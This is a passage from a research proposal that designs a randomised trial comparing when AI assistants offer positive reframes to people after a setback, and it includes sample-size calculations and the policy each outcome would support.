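Most of these arguments depend on whether early reframing affects how people cope later, and a randomised trial could test that. Researchers would recruit adults who had a setback in the past week, and refer anyone at risk of self-harm to proper help instead. Participants would describe what happened, rate how upset they feel when they think about it, and list anything they could still do.

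A model would then write one positive reframe for each person before anyone is assigned to a group. For the user who missed the promotion, it might be "Working at one thing for two years takes persistence, and a refusal doesn't undo that." This keeps the quality of the reframes the same across the groups, which differ only in what happens next:

| Group | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Immediate reframe | Gives the reframe in its first message, without acknowledging the feeling |
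| Acknowledgement, then reframe | Acknowledges the feeling, lets the person reply, then gives the reframe |
| Reframe on request | Acknowledges the feeling, asks whether the person wants another way to look at it, and gives the reframe only if they do |
| Acknowledgement only | Acknowledges the feeling and listens, without reframing |

The conversations should be about equally long, but participants should be free to leave early without losing their payment, so that researchers can also count those who give up.

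Researchers would measure distress immediately afterwards, after a week and after a month, with distress at one month as the main outcome. Each time, they would also ask how people were coping. At one week and one month, they would ask whether people had done anything on their list, whether they had talked to other people and how often they had gone back to an assistant about the same problem.

At the start, participants would describe what happened, so the model would have the facts in every group. This separates the effect of timing from the effect of missing information. A good result for immediate reframing would therefore apply only to assistants that already have the facts, not to one that has read only three short sentences. A later trial could withhold the description from the model and test whether asking for the facts helps.

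The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that is 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, slightly more than the 0.18 behind the earlier estimate of about 480 people per group. The usual formula gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 people per group.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If a third of participants drop out, researchers need to recruit 50% more people. They need still more if they make several comparisons, since each one is another chance of a false alarm.

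The most important comparisons are between acknowledgement followed by a reframe and each of three alternatives: an immediate reframe, a reframe on request, and acknowledgement alone. Dividing the 5% significance level equally among these three comparisons raises the critical z-value from 1.96 to 2.394.

| Assumption | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, no dropout | 392 | 1,568 |
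| One comparison, a third drop out | 588 | 2,352 |
| Three comparisons, no dropout | 523 | 2,092 |
| Three comparisons, a third drop out | 785 | 3,140 |

Adjusting for participants' initial distress would reduce these sample sizes. If initial distress correlates .5 with distress a month later, the trial would need about a quarter fewer people.

Researchers should also decide in advance which kinds of people might respond differently. They could compare people by whether they can still change the situation, by their self-esteem, and by whether they mainly feel sad or angry rather than worried or regretful. If researchers look at twenty characteristics afterwards, one will probably seem important by chance. Even planned comparisons need many participants. To detect that an effect is 0.2 standard deviations larger in one half of the participants than in the other, the trial would need four times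 as many people as it would to detect an overall effect of that size, or 1,568 per group before the adjustments. A trial of 3,140 could therefore detect only fairly large differences between kinds of people.

These results would support different policies:

| Result after a month | Policy it would support |
|---|---|
| Immediate reframing does as well as acknowledging first, and no more people leave | Worry less about order and more about whether the reframe is true |
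| Acknowledgement then reframing beats both immediate reframing and acknowledgement alone | Acknowledge first, then usually offer a reframe |
| Reframing on request does best, or as well as the best | Ask before reframing |
| Acknowledgement alone does as well as or better than the groups with reframes | Don't volunteer reframes, but give them to people who ask |
| Reframing reduces distress, but fewer people act on problems they could solve | Find out what the person can still change before reframing |

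When users can choose whether to get a reframe, researchers should count everyone in that group, including those who decline, because people who accept may be more likely to feel better anyway. If half accept and the reframe reduces their distress by 0.4 standard deviations, average distress across the whole group falls by only 0.2.

The measurements taken straight afterwards would also help developers decide whether to keep training assistants on quick ratings of emotional support. If immediate reframing does best after five minutes and worst after a month, they would have good reason to stop. If the rankings are the same at both times, quick ratings would be more trustworthy than they seem now.

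A finding of no difference would also be informative if the trial were large enough. With 392 people per group at follow-up, the margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations, so a measured difference of zero would make a large benefit or harm from timing very unlikely. Developers could then let users choose how the assistant responds, as long as it doesn't invent facts to cheer them up.
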